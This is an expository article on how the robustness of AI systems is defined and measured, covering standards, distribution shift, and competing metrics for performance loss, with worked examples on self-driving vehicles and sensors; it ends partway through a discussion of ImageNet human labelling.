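# Robustness as a matter of degree: measuring how well AI systems keep their performance when conditions change

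## What it means for a system to be robust

In engineering and computer science, robustness is a system's capacity to keep working well when conditions change. The idea is older than modern artificial intelligence. *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, cites a 2010 standard that defines robustness as the degree to which a system or component functions correctly with invalid inputs or in a stressful environment.

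Machine learning has made robustness harder to check. Developers fit a model to many examples instead of writing a rule for every case, so it is often hard to foresee how the model will handle a case unlike those examples. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that examined photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The model did as well as certified ophthalmologists during training, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

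People who buy, regulate or rely on AI systems want to know how robust a particular system is. To answer them, an evaluator needs terms for what changed, what was supposed to stay the same, and how much the change would have lowered performance in any case.

### System, task and environment

Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Robustness*, divide every application of a computer program into a system, a task and an environment. The system is the thing under test, the task is what someone has asked it to do, and the environment is the conditions under which it performs the task. In their running example of a self-driving vehicle, the vehicle is the system, reaching the passenger's destination is the task, and the available roads, traffic and weather make up the environment.

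Performance is whatever desirable feature of the vehicle's driving an evaluator measures: travel time, distance, fuel use, safety, or several of these. According to arc42, a reference site on software quality, software engineers often use the word for speed and efficiency alone. In AI it means how well a system does its task. Jensen and colleagues call a system robust if its performance changes as little as possible when the task or the environment changes. For example, the task changes when a passenger picks a new destination, and the environment changes when a construction crew digs up the streets around it. The vehicle is robust to both changes if it stays about as safe and finds its way about as well as before.

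An evaluator therefore has to observe the vehicle at least twice, once in the baseline condition (the task and environment before the change) and once in the changed condition (the task and environment after it). Jensen and colleagues think robustness is typically a relative concept, not an absolute one, because a change can make the task itself harder or easier, so that even a theoretically optimal system would do better or worse after it. For example, a more distant destination takes longer to reach however well the vehicle drives. Weather, traffic, roadworks and the time of day can have similar effects, so a longer journey does not prove that the vehicle is fragile.

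They take this to imply that robustness is continuous, not binary. On their view, a system can only be more or less robust than some alternative system. They still use "robust" on its own for convenience, and ask readers to understand it as "more, rather than less, robust".

### Three ways of being robust

Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can hold its performance steady. An *invariant* system does not react to the change, so the vehicle drives the same way whatever the lighting, the temperature or the state of the road. A *responsive* system adjusts its behaviour to the conditions but carries nothing over from one trip to the next. Such a vehicle slows down when snow or fallen leaves hide the road, and will do the same the next time. An *adaptive* system changes with experience. After several trips through wind-driven dust, the vehicle's software has a better estimate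 of how dust affects braking, and the vehicle drives differently in dust from then on.

Jensen and colleagues say that, all else being equal, engineers prefer an invariant system because it loses no time adjusting. But they expect responsive and adaptive systems to cope with a wider range of changes. A single vehicle can combine all three by ignoring a change of light (invariance), slowing for snow (responsiveness) and learning about dust (adaptation).

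The examples also show that steady behaviour differs from steady performance. A vehicle that holds its speed through a snowstorm arrives on time but runs a greater risk of a crash, while one that slows down keeps its safety record but arrives late. Which vehicle counts as robust depends on whether the evaluator measures punctuality or safety. In their illustrations, Jensen and colleagues accordingly tie invariance to delivery time and responsiveness to safety.

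### The wording in standards

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary issued jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, has a shorter definition, under which a system is robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". According to a note under the entry, the committee took the sentence from another of its standards, ISO/IEC 22989, and replaced "any" with "a variety of".

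The change from "any" to "a variety of circumstances" is small, but there is a good reason for it, whether or not the committee had that reason in mind. No useful system could satisfy the version with "any" if it were taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote cite the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of mathematical results about learning, to support the point that some conditions always exist in which a model's performance drops. A system can meet the version with "a variety of circumstances", but that phrase leaves open which circumstances count and how much performance a system can lose while still maintaining its level.

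*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), repeats the ISO/IEC sentence as its definition of "robustness or generalizability". NIST also wants systems to function appropriately in uses that nobody first anticipated, and to keep potential harm to people low when they operate in an unexpected setting. Limiting harm is a separate requirement from maintaining performance. A vehicle that pulls over in a blizzard is no longer doing its task, but stopping may have protected its passengers. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists the capability to "degrade gracefully" under a different entry, resilience. NIST is currently revising the framework.

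ISO/IEC (2025), a draft standard on statistical tests of neural networks (the kind of model behind most current AI), again describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", but calls this a general goal with several underlying properties. Its working rules are much more specific. Developers must state at the outset which perturbations, or disturbances of the input, the system is meant to withstand. They must also set performance thresholds and justify them in writing. For a self-driving vehicle, the draft suggests starting from the intended conditions of use and breaking them down into weather, lighting and road conditions.

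### A definition with four parts

What ISO/IEC leaves to the developer's paperwork, Freiesleben and Grote build into the definition itself. In ordinary speech, they observe, "robust" describes one thing on its own, such as a person with a resilient immune system or a reliable coffee machine. The word then suggests stability across many situations without naming them, and nobody can test that. They replace it with a relation that has four parts, which the vehicle can illustrate with invented values:

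| Part | What it fixes | For the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What has to stay stable | The share of trips it completes without a human taking over |
| Modifier | What changes | Snowfall along the route |
| Domain | Which changes to the modifier count | Anything from no snow to five centimetres an hour |
| Tolerance | How much the target may change | Five percentage points |

The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote also put this as a formula. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if and only if

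d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α, for every m in D.

Here the distance d measures how far apart two states of the target are. For the vehicle, it could be the difference between two completion rates. The choice of d is in effect a fifth ingredient, and Freiesleben and Grote list it with domain and tolerance among the settings a user has to tune to the application.

The expression do(M = m) comes from the mathematical study of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, as in an experiment. The formula compares the target as it stands with the target as it would be if snow fell and nothing else about the choice of trips changed. Comparing snowy and dry trips in the vehicle's log would mix the effect of the snow with the effect of people's travel decisions, because people may stay at home when it snows unless the trip is short or urgent. The system is robust if the target *would*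 stay stable under the intervention, even if nobody carries it out, so a good simulator can supply evidence about robustness.

Tolerance depends on what is at stake. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The user also chooses the domain, by asking what might plausibly change and which worst case needs a guarantee. The domain serves as a change set, the collection of changes over which someone claims robustness. "Change set" is the safer name because ISO/IEC uses "domain" for the range of inputs a system is meant to handle.

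Because d is a distance, the formula treats improvements and losses alike. A vehicle that completed many more trips once the roads emptied would break the tolerance, though few users would complain. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, restate the definition in a one-sided form, in which the changes must not *degrade* performance below the permitted level. A vehicle that fails every trip in all weather also satisfies the formula, because its performance never changes. Freiesleben and Grote guard against such cases by adding that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful for a model that already does reasonably well under its training conditions. They also call robustness a "binary predicate", since the formula gives only a yes or a no, which is hard to reconcile with the view of Jensen and colleagues that robustness comes in degrees.

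Freiesleben and Grote also apply the same scheme to targets other than performance, including a model's individual predictions and the explanations that software produces for them. They regard performance after deployment as the most important target, and the modifier that researchers most often pair with it is the data the model receives.

### Distribution shift

A distribution describes which cases occur and how often. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and test it on the part they held back. The test score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same kind, but it may not predict how the model will do on other kinds of data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or first test a model and the data it later receives.

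Sometimes only the inputs change. A self-driving car trained mostly on footage from dry cities will encounter far more snow in the mountains, but a stop sign still means stop. If X is the input and Y is the correct answer, P(X) has changed but P(Y | X), the relation between input and answer, has not. Statisticians call this a covariate shift. In other cases the relation changes as well. Freiesleben and Grote imagine a model trained on data from 2020 to predict from a patient's symptoms whether the patient has COVID-19. Dry cough and loss of smell were clear signs of the disease then. By the end of 2022 the virus had mutated and these symptoms were less common among infected people, so the relation the model had learned no longer fitted new patients.

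A shift can occur when only the proportions of familiar inputs change. ISO/IEC give the example of a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used by a group that is 80 per cent male. Suppose it gets 95 per cent of women's utterances right and 85 per cent of men's. Its overall accuracy would fall from 90 to 87 per cent, even though it handles each voice as before.

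Using a model can also cause a shift. Freiesleben and Grote suggest that if a hospital relied on a model's forecasts to decide whom to treat first, high-risk patients or people who distrust algorithms might go elsewhere, and the model would then make forecasts for a population it was not trained on.

### Incidental and adversarial change

Ben Braiek and Khomh distinguish non-adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that arise naturally or imitate natural ones, from adversarial robustness, which concerns changes that an opponent designs to make the model fail. Their examples are snow on a traffic sign and a patch that someone sticks on the sign to mislead passing vehicles. Adversarial changes can be too slight for a person to see. Ben Braiek and Khomh, like Freiesleben and Grote, describe a medical case in which imperceptible noise in photographs of moles led a model to classify them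 as malignant tumours. Adversarial changes can also be plainly visible. Researchers have disabled the motion-sensing vision of self-driving cars by placing a coloured patch in the scene.

Natural and adversarial changes can look alike. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention that testers imitate snow by turning part of a sign's image white, and an attacker could whiten the same pixels. The difference is that an attacker searches for the vision system's weak points, while snow falls independently of them. A vehicle that reads nearly every snow-covered sign correctly may therefore still misread one that an attacker has altered, so good performance in bad weather is poor evidence of robustness to attack. Some behaviour falls between the two. Loan applicants who make small transactions to raise their credit score are adapting to the model for their own benefit, without necessarily wanting it to fail.

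Researchers and standards bodies disagree on whether robustness includes resistance to attack. Jensen and colleagues exclude adversarial change from robustness and assign it to "security" or "resilience". NIST likewise lists adversarial examples among security concerns, and ISO/IEC define security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts. Freiesleben and Grote, by contrast, treat adversarial robustness as one of several sub-types of robustness. When an author calls a model "robust", the reader therefore has to find out which definition the author is using.

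### Robust in what, to what, compared with what

Suppose that a self-driving vehicle completes 98 per cent of its trips without human help on dry roads and 90 per cent in heavy snow. We can't tell from these figures alone whether it is robust, because they measure only completed trips. Its collision record might be no worse in snow, if the vehicle handed over to a human whenever it could not see the lane, or it might be much worse. We also can't infer from them how the vehicle would perform in fog, at roadworks or with doctored signs.

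Even with both of these settled, we need a standard to judge whether a loss of eight percentage points is large or small. The vehicle fails under the five-point tolerance in the table above, but would pass if an operator accepted ten. When Freiesleben and Grote call robustness relative, they mean relative to the model's own initial state, which here is only the 98 per cent from which the eight points are counted. Jensen and colleagues have a further comparison in mind, with how other vehicles would perform on the same roads. If a rival fell from 98 to 80 per cent, the first vehicle would be more robust. If the snow had made some of those roads impassable, any vehicle would have suffered part of the eight-point loss.

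## How a loss of performance is measured, and why the scale matters

The vehicle's fall from 98 to 90 per cent can be described as a loss of eight percentage points, as keeping 92 per cent of its completed trips, or as needing a human five times as often, on 10 trips in a hundred instead of 2. All three figures are correct, and for a single vehicle it hardly matters which one an operator quotes. The choice matters when comparing two vehicles that begin at different levels, because one figure may favour the first and another the second.

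An evaluator also has to decide what should stay the same when conditions change. Papers use "robust" for systems whose answers are stable, for systems whose scores are stable, and for systems that score well after the change. A system often has some of these properties but not others.

### Stable answers, stable scores and high scores

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, call a model robust if it gives equivalent answers to inputs with the same meaning. In one example, they asked a Llama 2 chat model whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The model wrongly answered yes, but it answered no when they dropped the question mark or typed the question in capitals. Output consistency is the share of test items on which a system gives the same answer to every version of the input, so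 this question lowers the model's score regardless of which answer is right.

A stable score is a weaker requirement than stable answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After the questions are reworded, it again gets 80 right, but ten of its correct answers have become wrong and ten of its wrong answers have become correct. The model has changed its answer to at least 20 questions with no change in its score. Ackerman and colleagues found gains and losses of this kind in real models. Llama 3 Instruct averaged 0.37 on a set of factual questions and 0.33 on altered versions of them. On their scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the average change was −0.04, but the average size of the change regardless of direction was 0.15. For the same reason, *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports both the relative loss of score and a measure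 based on tasks whose outcome changes in either direction.

*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) uses "robustness accuracy" to mean accuracy after every test item has been perturbed. By that measure, a system whose accuracy falls from 0.99 to 0.83 scores higher than one that stays at 0.80, although only the second kept its performance. The first is still the better choice for anyone who will use the system only in the changed condition.

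### The classifier that always gives the same answer

A program that checks photographs of the eye for disease would have perfect output consistency if it always answered "healthy", because poor light, a dirty lens or a new camera could not change its answer. If one patient in ten were ill both before and after such a change, its accuracy would also stay at 90 per cent. The program would still be useless, because it would never find anyone who is ill.

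Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, call a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, "robust by definition" and want a robustness metric to reflect that. They require that the metric not rise as the change gets stronger, and that it distinguish models only by how they respond to the change, not by how well they do the task. They argue that accuracy meets the first requirement but fails the second, because it gives a perfect classifier and a constant one different scores even though neither reacts to the change. Accuracy also doesn't reflect confidence, so a model that barely prefers the right answer scores the same as one that strongly prefers it.

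Their replacement, *posterior agreement*, compares a model's probabilities for each possible label on a test set with its probabilities on a changed copy of that set. For each image, the evaluator multiplies the probability of a label before the change by its probability after the change, and adds up these products over all the labels. The sum is the chance that two labels, one drawn at random from each set of probabilities, are the same. With N images, K labels, the original set X′ and the changed set X″, the metric is

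PA = max over β ≥ 0 of (1/N) Σᵢ log( K Σⱼ pᵢ(j | X′) pᵢ(j | X″) ).

The number β sharpens or flattens all the probabilities at once. A high β raises the score of a model whose preferred labels stay the same, and a low β reduces the penalty when they differ. The evaluator uses whichever β gives the highest agreement. The result lies between 0 and log K, and the formula does not use the correct labels.

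Carvalho and colleagues tested posterior agreement on image classifiers under attack. An undefended network looked more robust when scored by an accuracy-based measure than by posterior agreement, especially when the attack had altered only a few of the images. The network was about as confident in its wrong answers after the attack as it had been in its correct answers before it, which accuracy would not have revealed.

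A second experiment supports the metric less clearly. The team altered up to five features of images of handwritten digits, including hue, position and texture. With all five altered, the models got more digits wrong, but posterior agreement stayed about the same or rose slightly. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that robustness does not depend only on how unfamiliar the images are. But a slight rise seems to conflict with their own first requirement, unless the number of altered features is a poor measure of how strong the change is. Posterior agreement also did not reflect the drop in accuracy, which would matter to a post office that needed the digits read correctly.

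They then used posterior agreement to choose which version of a model to keep after training. In most cases this worked better than choosing by accuracy on the validation data. The largest gain was 16.6 points, from 73.1 per cent, and the worst result was a loss of 2.8 points. They compared the chosen models by accuracy on shifted data, so even here the benefit of posterior agreement was better performance.

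Other researchers accept the odd conclusion that a useless system can be robust, but without basing a metric on it. Yu, Khan and Xu say in *Measuring Robustness for NLP* (2022) that a translation system with consistently terrible results is robust under their definition. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues describe robustness as "orthogonal to performance" in their survey of computer vision, *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023).

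Jensen and colleagues include performance in their definition of robustness, and there are good reasons to do so. One is that some changes in conditions should change what a system does. If a road closes, a vehicle that keeps to its route behaves consistently but doesn't reach its destination.

Stability can also preserve mistakes. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy* points out that when accuracy is below one half, more stable predictions lower the accuracy after a perturbation. Suppose a model is right on 40 per cent of items in a yes-or-no task, and a perturbation flips one answer in ten, regardless of whether it was right. Per hundred items, the model keeps 36 of its 40 correct answers and gains 6 from the 60 wrong ones, for a total of 42, compared with 40 if no answers had flipped.

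Even counting correct answers after the change does not rule out the constant classifier, so the evaluator also needs the score on unaltered inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) constructs a case in which a classifier that always outputs "positive" has the lowest possible error on inputs that an opponent may slightly alter, while the classifier that does best on unaltered inputs has a large error on these inputs. The constant classifier's weakness shows only in its large error on unaltered inputs.

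Many researchers, including Freiesleben and Grote, require a model to reach an adequate baseline score before they assess its robustness. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of how altered instructions affect language models' performance, narrowed its selection to six models because others performed unsatisfactorily even with clean instructions. Output consistency and posterior agreement can supplement measurements of performance but cannot replace them. They are most useful where the correct answers are unknown, as is common after deployment.

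### Formulas for the loss

A system's accuracy is p₀ in the baseline condition and p₁ in the changed condition, and g is the accuracy that pure guessing would reach. Suppose two systems take the same multiple-choice test with four options per question, so g is 0.25. System A's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and system B's falls from 0.50 to 0.44.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B | Smaller loss |
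|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | p₀ − p₁ | 0.08 | 0.06 | B |
| Retention | p₁ / p₀ | 91% | 88% | A |
| Performance drop rate | 1 − p₁ / p₀ | 8.9% | 12% | A |
| Growth of the error rate | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | 1.8 times | 1.12 times | B |
| Change in log-odds | ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) | 0.68 | 0.24 | B |
| Chance-corrected retention | (p₁ − g) / (p₀ − g) | 88% | 76% | A |

The drop is the simplest of these measures, and *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats a larger drop as a sign of lower robustness. *Too Big to Fool* (2024) argues that equal drops can mean different things. If one model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent and another's from 60 to 55, both lose five percentage points, but the first loses 6.25 per cent of its original accuracy and the second 8.33 per cent. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, makes the same argument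 and proposes a score that, for equal drops, rates the model with the lower starting accuracy as less robust.

The objection is fair, but we could equally divide the loss by the model's original error rate instead of its accuracy. The first model's error rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent, an increase of a quarter, and the second model's rises from 40 to 45 per cent, an increase of an eighth. By this measure, the first model looks worse. The objection therefore shows that a five-point loss must be judged against a baseline, but not whether that baseline should be accuracy or error rate.

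The same reversal occurs in published results. *GSM-Plus* (2024) tested models on school mathematics problems and on variations of them. GPT-4 fell from 93.25 to 85.58 per cent, and the much weaker LLaMA-2-7B from 13.42 to 8.12. The benchmark's main measure is the performance drop rate, which is 8.23 per cent for GPT-4 and 39.49 per cent for LLaMA-2-7B. By that measure GPT-4 is far more robust. But its score fell by more points (7.7 against 5.3), and its errors more than doubled while those of LLaMA-2-7B grew by only 6 per cent. Few people would conclude from these last two comparisons that LLaMA-2-7B copes better with unfamiliar problems, because it solved so few of the original problems that its score had little room to fall.

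Retention and the performance drop rate carry the same information, since they always add up to one. On both measures, an improvement counts for more than a decline between the same two scores. Ackerman and colleagues show that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives a performance drop rate of 87.5 per cent, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −700 per cent. A single improvement can therefore greatly change an average over several results.

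The drop rate is also undefined when the original score is zero and the later score is not. This matters when researchers compute the rate for each question and then average the results, because a wrong answer scores zero. In the earlier example of 100 questions with ten losses and ten gains, each loss has a drop rate of 1, while the gains have no rate and are left out of the average. If the other eighty questions count as 0, the average is 10 divided by 90, or 11 per cent, although the model's overall score did not change. Computing the rate once from the two overall scores, as *GSM-Plus* does, avoids this problem.

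Ackerman and colleagues instead propose a measure from statistics, Cohen's *h*, which is 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₀. It is defined for every pair of scores, and reversing a change reverses only its sign, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives 1.57 and the opposite fall gives −1.57. They divide *h* by π to get the scale from −1 to 1. For systems A and B, *h* is −0.23 and −0.12, so B again has the smaller loss. The symmetry solves the problem with improvements, but it is no reason to prefer this ranking of A and B to one from another measure.

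Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the number of correct answers for each wrong one. System A's odds fall from 9 to about 4.6, and system B's from 1 to about 0.79. The table gives the change in each system's log-odds. On this scale, which researchers also use to fit trend lines across many models, A's loss is nearly three times B's.

Some papers overstate what retention can show. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of software that finds objects in noisy images, calls retention independent of absolute performance and therefore suitable for comparing models and datasets. But it also reports a linear relationship between the models' accuracy and their retention. Dividing by p₀ ensures only that models losing the same proportion of their accuracy get the same retention. If more accurate models keep a larger share of their accuracy, retention will still rise with accuracy, and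 we can't tell from the ratio alone whether those models are more robust or the ratio overstates their robustness.

The choice of denominator affects Yu and colleagues' measure of how much a system's score varies across many kinds of text. They argue that the same variance means greater inconsistency when the average score is 10 per cent than when it is 70 per cent, so they divide the variance by the average score. But the algorithm they print divides by the average *error*, which would be 90 per cent in the first case and 30 per cent in the second. The weaker system would then be rated as more consistent.

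### Floors and ceilings

A system that already scores near the minimum cannot fall much further, and this floor effect can look like robustness. Flan-T5-XXL, one of the models that Ackerman and colleagues tested, averaged 0.13 on the factual questions both before and after they were altered. Its score on that dataset did not drop, but it had little room to fall. Research on human memory has the same problem. *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* compares people who studied material a different number of times. After a week, 9 of the 20 people who had studied it only twice scored zero, and the paper warns that this may have hidden faster forgetting in that group.

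On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the guessing rate, g. If system B lost all ability to answer the questions and guessed, it would score 0.25. Its retention would be 50 per cent, which suggests partial success, but its chance-corrected retention would be zero. The correction formula follows from a simple model in which a system can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random, so that its accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives (p − g) / (1 − g). For system A, k falls from 0.87 to 0.76, and for system B, from 0.33 to 0.25. Dividing each system's later value by its earlier one gives the 88 and 76 per cent in the table.

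That model is crude, because a system may rule out two options and guess between the others, or favour whichever option comes first. The correction also becomes erratic when scores are close to chance. A system that moves from 0.26 to 0.27 has a chance-corrected retention of 200 per cent, although it gave only one more correct answer in a hundred.

When a test is so easy that a system gets nearly everything right even after its abilities have weakened, the drop will be close to zero, even for systems that would differ clearly on harder questions. Error growth and log-odds have the opposite weakness near the top of the scale, because they magnify small differences. A fall from 0.999 to 0.997 triples the error rate and changes the log-odds by 1.1, more than system A's fall of eight points. On a test of 1,000 questions, that tripling would come from two additional mistakes.

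### Why a different scale can reverse the ranking

A test that avoids both ends of the scale removes these distortions but does not settle the disagreement over A and B. Psychologists worked out the reason decades ago in experiments on memory. In statistics, two factors *interact* if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Saying that A loses more performance than B from the same change therefore means that system and condition interact.

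Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds, under two study conditions. The share of correct responses falls further in the second condition. The researcher wants to know how fast the quality of the information in memory declines, but nobody knows exactly how quality translates into correct responses. Loftus applied four possible translations, a straight line and three curves, to the same data. Quality declined faster in the second condition under the straight line and one of the curves, equally in both conditions under another curve, and faster in the first condition under the last.

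Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a car journey of 100 kilometres. Driving at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but the same increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. They regard floor and ceiling effects as a symptom of this general problem, and describe a case from response times in which the problem arises without floor or ceiling effects. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, likewise warn that an apparent interaction may be two separate effects that add up, distorted by a nonlinear measure.

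Most of the formulas for A and B are subtractions on different scales. The drop subtracts the scores themselves. Retention amounts to subtracting their logarithms, which stretches the low end of the scale. Error growth amounts to subtracting the logarithms of the error rates, which stretches the high end. The change in log-odds is the sum of the two logarithmic differences and stretches both ends. If we take the square root of each score before subtracting, A and B lose almost the same amount, 0.043 and 0.044.

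Loftus also identified which interactions remain after every such stretching, provided that the new scale keeps the scores in the same order. They are the ones in which the lines cross. Suppose a system C fell from 0.90 to 0.40 while B fell from 0.50 to 0.44. C started above B and finished below it, so B's entire fall lies within C's, and C has lost more on any such scale. The same holds if two systems start from the same score and one ends lower. A starts ahead of B and stays ahead, so which of them is more robust depends on the scale.

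*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) measures how many places a model gains or loses in an accuracy ranking when noise is added to the images. A rank changes only when one model overtakes another, so stretching the accuracy scale doesn't affect it. But rank changes can't show whether A or B is more robust, because neither overtakes the other. The result also depends on which models are in the ranking, since a model with many close rivals can lose several places through a tiny loss of accuracy.

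Loftus assumed that researchers care about correct responses only as evidence of something hidden, such as the information in a person's memory, but people who run AI systems often care about the responses themselves. If a failed task costs money, they need to know how many tasks fail. So the psychologists' result undermines the claim that A is inherently more fragile than B, but not the claim that A will produce more additional failures.

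### Which scale fits which question

Suppose that A and B each handle 1,000 tasks a day, and their performance falls as before.

An operator who pays a fixed sum for every failure should look at the drop. The change causes 80 additional failures a day with A and 60 with B. If a team takes over the failed tasks, its manager needs to know how much the error rate grows. A's team has to handle 180 tasks a day instead of 100 and will probably be overwhelmed, while B's has to handle 560 instead of 500.

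Retention suits an operator who needs a fixed number of successes and can make up for failures by attempting more tasks. To get the same number of successes as before, A has to attempt about 10 per cent more tasks and B about 14 per cent more. The performance drop rate expresses the same change as the share of daily output lost. On a multiple-choice test, where some correct answers are lucky guesses, chance-corrected retention estimates how much of the system's knowledge is still usable.

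The change in log-odds suits researchers who think of a change in conditions as working against an underlying ability and want to compare the strength of that effect at different levels of accuracy. This requires a statistical model in which equally strong effects shift the log-odds equally, and the researchers have to check whether the model fits their data. Output consistency is useful when the concern is that two customers who ask the same thing in different words will get different answers.

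None of these figures is enough to decide which system to use. The change adds more failures for A than for B and puts much more strain on A's support team. But A still completes 820 tasks a day in the changed condition, compared with 440 for B.

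## When the change makes the task itself harder

The measures applied to systems A and B all compare a system's score after the change with its own earlier score, so a system whose score doesn't drop gets the best possible result. That is the wrong standard when the change would lower even an optimal system's score, as the more distant destination does in the example from Jensen and colleagues.

### The optimum and the shortfall

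Suppose we knew how well the best possible system would perform. Call its performance o₀ in the baseline condition and o₁ in the changed condition. These two numbers measure the task's *inherent difficulty*: the lower the optimum, the harder the task is for every system. A system's *shortfall* is the optimum minus the performance it reaches, so s₀ = o₀ − p₀ and s₁ = o₁ − p₁. It follows that p₀ = o₀ − s₀ and p₁ = o₁ − s₁, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

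p₁ − p₀ = (o₁ − o₀) − (s₁ − s₀).

The change in a system's performance equals the change in the optimum minus the change in the system's shortfall. This holds for every system and every change because it follows from the definitions alone.

The vehicle in the earlier example fell from 98 to 90 per cent in snow. If snow had blocked the road on five trips in a hundred, the optimum would have fallen from 100 to 95 per cent, and the vehicle's shortfall from the optimum would have grown from two points to five. Five points of its eight-point drop would then have been unavoidable, and a better vehicle could have avoided the other three.

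It is tempting to take the growth of the shortfall as the measure of robustness, but that can go badly wrong.

### A sensor in fog

Suppose a system has to detect whether there is an obstacle ahead using one sensor. Obstacles are present half the time, whatever the weather. The sensor is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 80 per cent in fog, and it misses obstacles as often as it reports ones that aren't there. With no other information, no system can do better than repeat the sensor's reading, so even the best system's accuracy falls by 15 percentage points in fog.

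A second system repeats the sensor's answer but flips one answer in nine at random. It is right when it keeps a correct answer or flips a wrong one. Its accuracy in clear weather is therefore 0.95 × 8/9 + 0.05 × 1/9, or 85 per cent. The same calculation with the sensor's accuracy in fog gives 73.3 per cent. A third system ignores the sensor and answers by tossing a coin.

| System | Clear | Fog | Drop | Shortfall, clear | Shortfall, fog | Share of the optimum's margin, clear | Share of the optimum's margin, fog |
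|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sensor | 95% | 80% | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flips one answer in nine | 85% | 73.3% | 11.7 | 10 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 | 45 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If we measure robustness by the drop in performance, the coin-flipper is the most robust of the three systems and the optimal system is the least. Subtracting the unavoidable 15 points from each drop doesn't change this order. The coin-flipper's shortfall from the optimal system even shrinks by 15 points, because fog brings the optimal system closer to chance while the coin-flipper performs the same as before.

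The last two columns correct for this by showing each system's margin over chance divided by the optimum's, which is (p − 0.5) / (o − 0.5) when there are two equally common answers. The results are 1, 0.78 and 0 in both weathers, so the three systems are equally stable and differ only in how good they are. The ratios stay the same because flipping a share f of the answers at random multiplies the margin over chance by 1 − 2f, whatever the sensor's accuracy. For one answer in nine, that is 7/9, or about 0.78.

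Suppose a fourth, fragile system repeats the sensor's answer in clear weather but flips one answer in six in fog. Its accuracy falls from 95 to 70 per cent, and its share of the optimum's margin falls from 1 to 0.67. The fog accounts for 15 points of the 25-point drop, and the flipped answers account for the other 10.

Chance-corrected retention alone would not have given this result. It is 67 per cent for both the optimal system and the one that flips one answer in nine, which could be misread as both losing a third of their ability. Only a comparison with the optimum shows that this loss occurred because the fog made the task harder for every system.

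The example makes two assumptions that real cases rarely meet. The first is that we know the second system treats the sensor's answers the same way in all weathers, which is why dividing the margins is the right comparison. On the log-odds scale, the optimal system loses 1.56 and the second system 0.72, so they no longer look equally stable. The second assumption is that the information available to the best possible system is fixed. If a manufacturer could add a radar that stays 95 per cent accurate in fog, the optimum would not fall at all, and a vehicle that merely repeated the old sensor's answers would fall 15 points short of it. An evaluator who uses an optimum therefore has to say which inputs it may use.

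### Changes that keep the right answer

Outside invented examples, evaluators rarely know the optimum, so they need a stand-in. One method is to test only changes that should leave the optimum unchanged. If a reworded question keeps the same answer and information, then o₁ equals o₀, and the entire drop in performance is an increase in the shortfall.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and on other sets of images. To keep accuracies comparable, they chose natural distribution shifts for which people had thoroughly checked the labels. They inferred that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap in accuracy between the original and the shifted images.

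Correct labels are not quite enough for that inference. A change keeps the optimum the same only if it preserves both the right answer and the evidence needed to find it. Fog makes an obstacle on the road harder to see, even though the right answer stays the same. Photographs can also lack the necessary evidence. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that many of ImageNet's dog labels come from descriptions by the dogs' owners, and that a picture alone may not be enough to tell similar breeds apart. Such a label can be correct even though no classifier could work it out from the image.

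### People as a reference

Taori and colleagues also had evidence from human performance, which came from an attempt to rebuild ImageNet's test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied the originals, and chose images from a similar period. They paid online workers to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given class, such as a particular kind of bird. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*. The team mixed original images into the grids so that they could measure selection frequencies for the old test set too.

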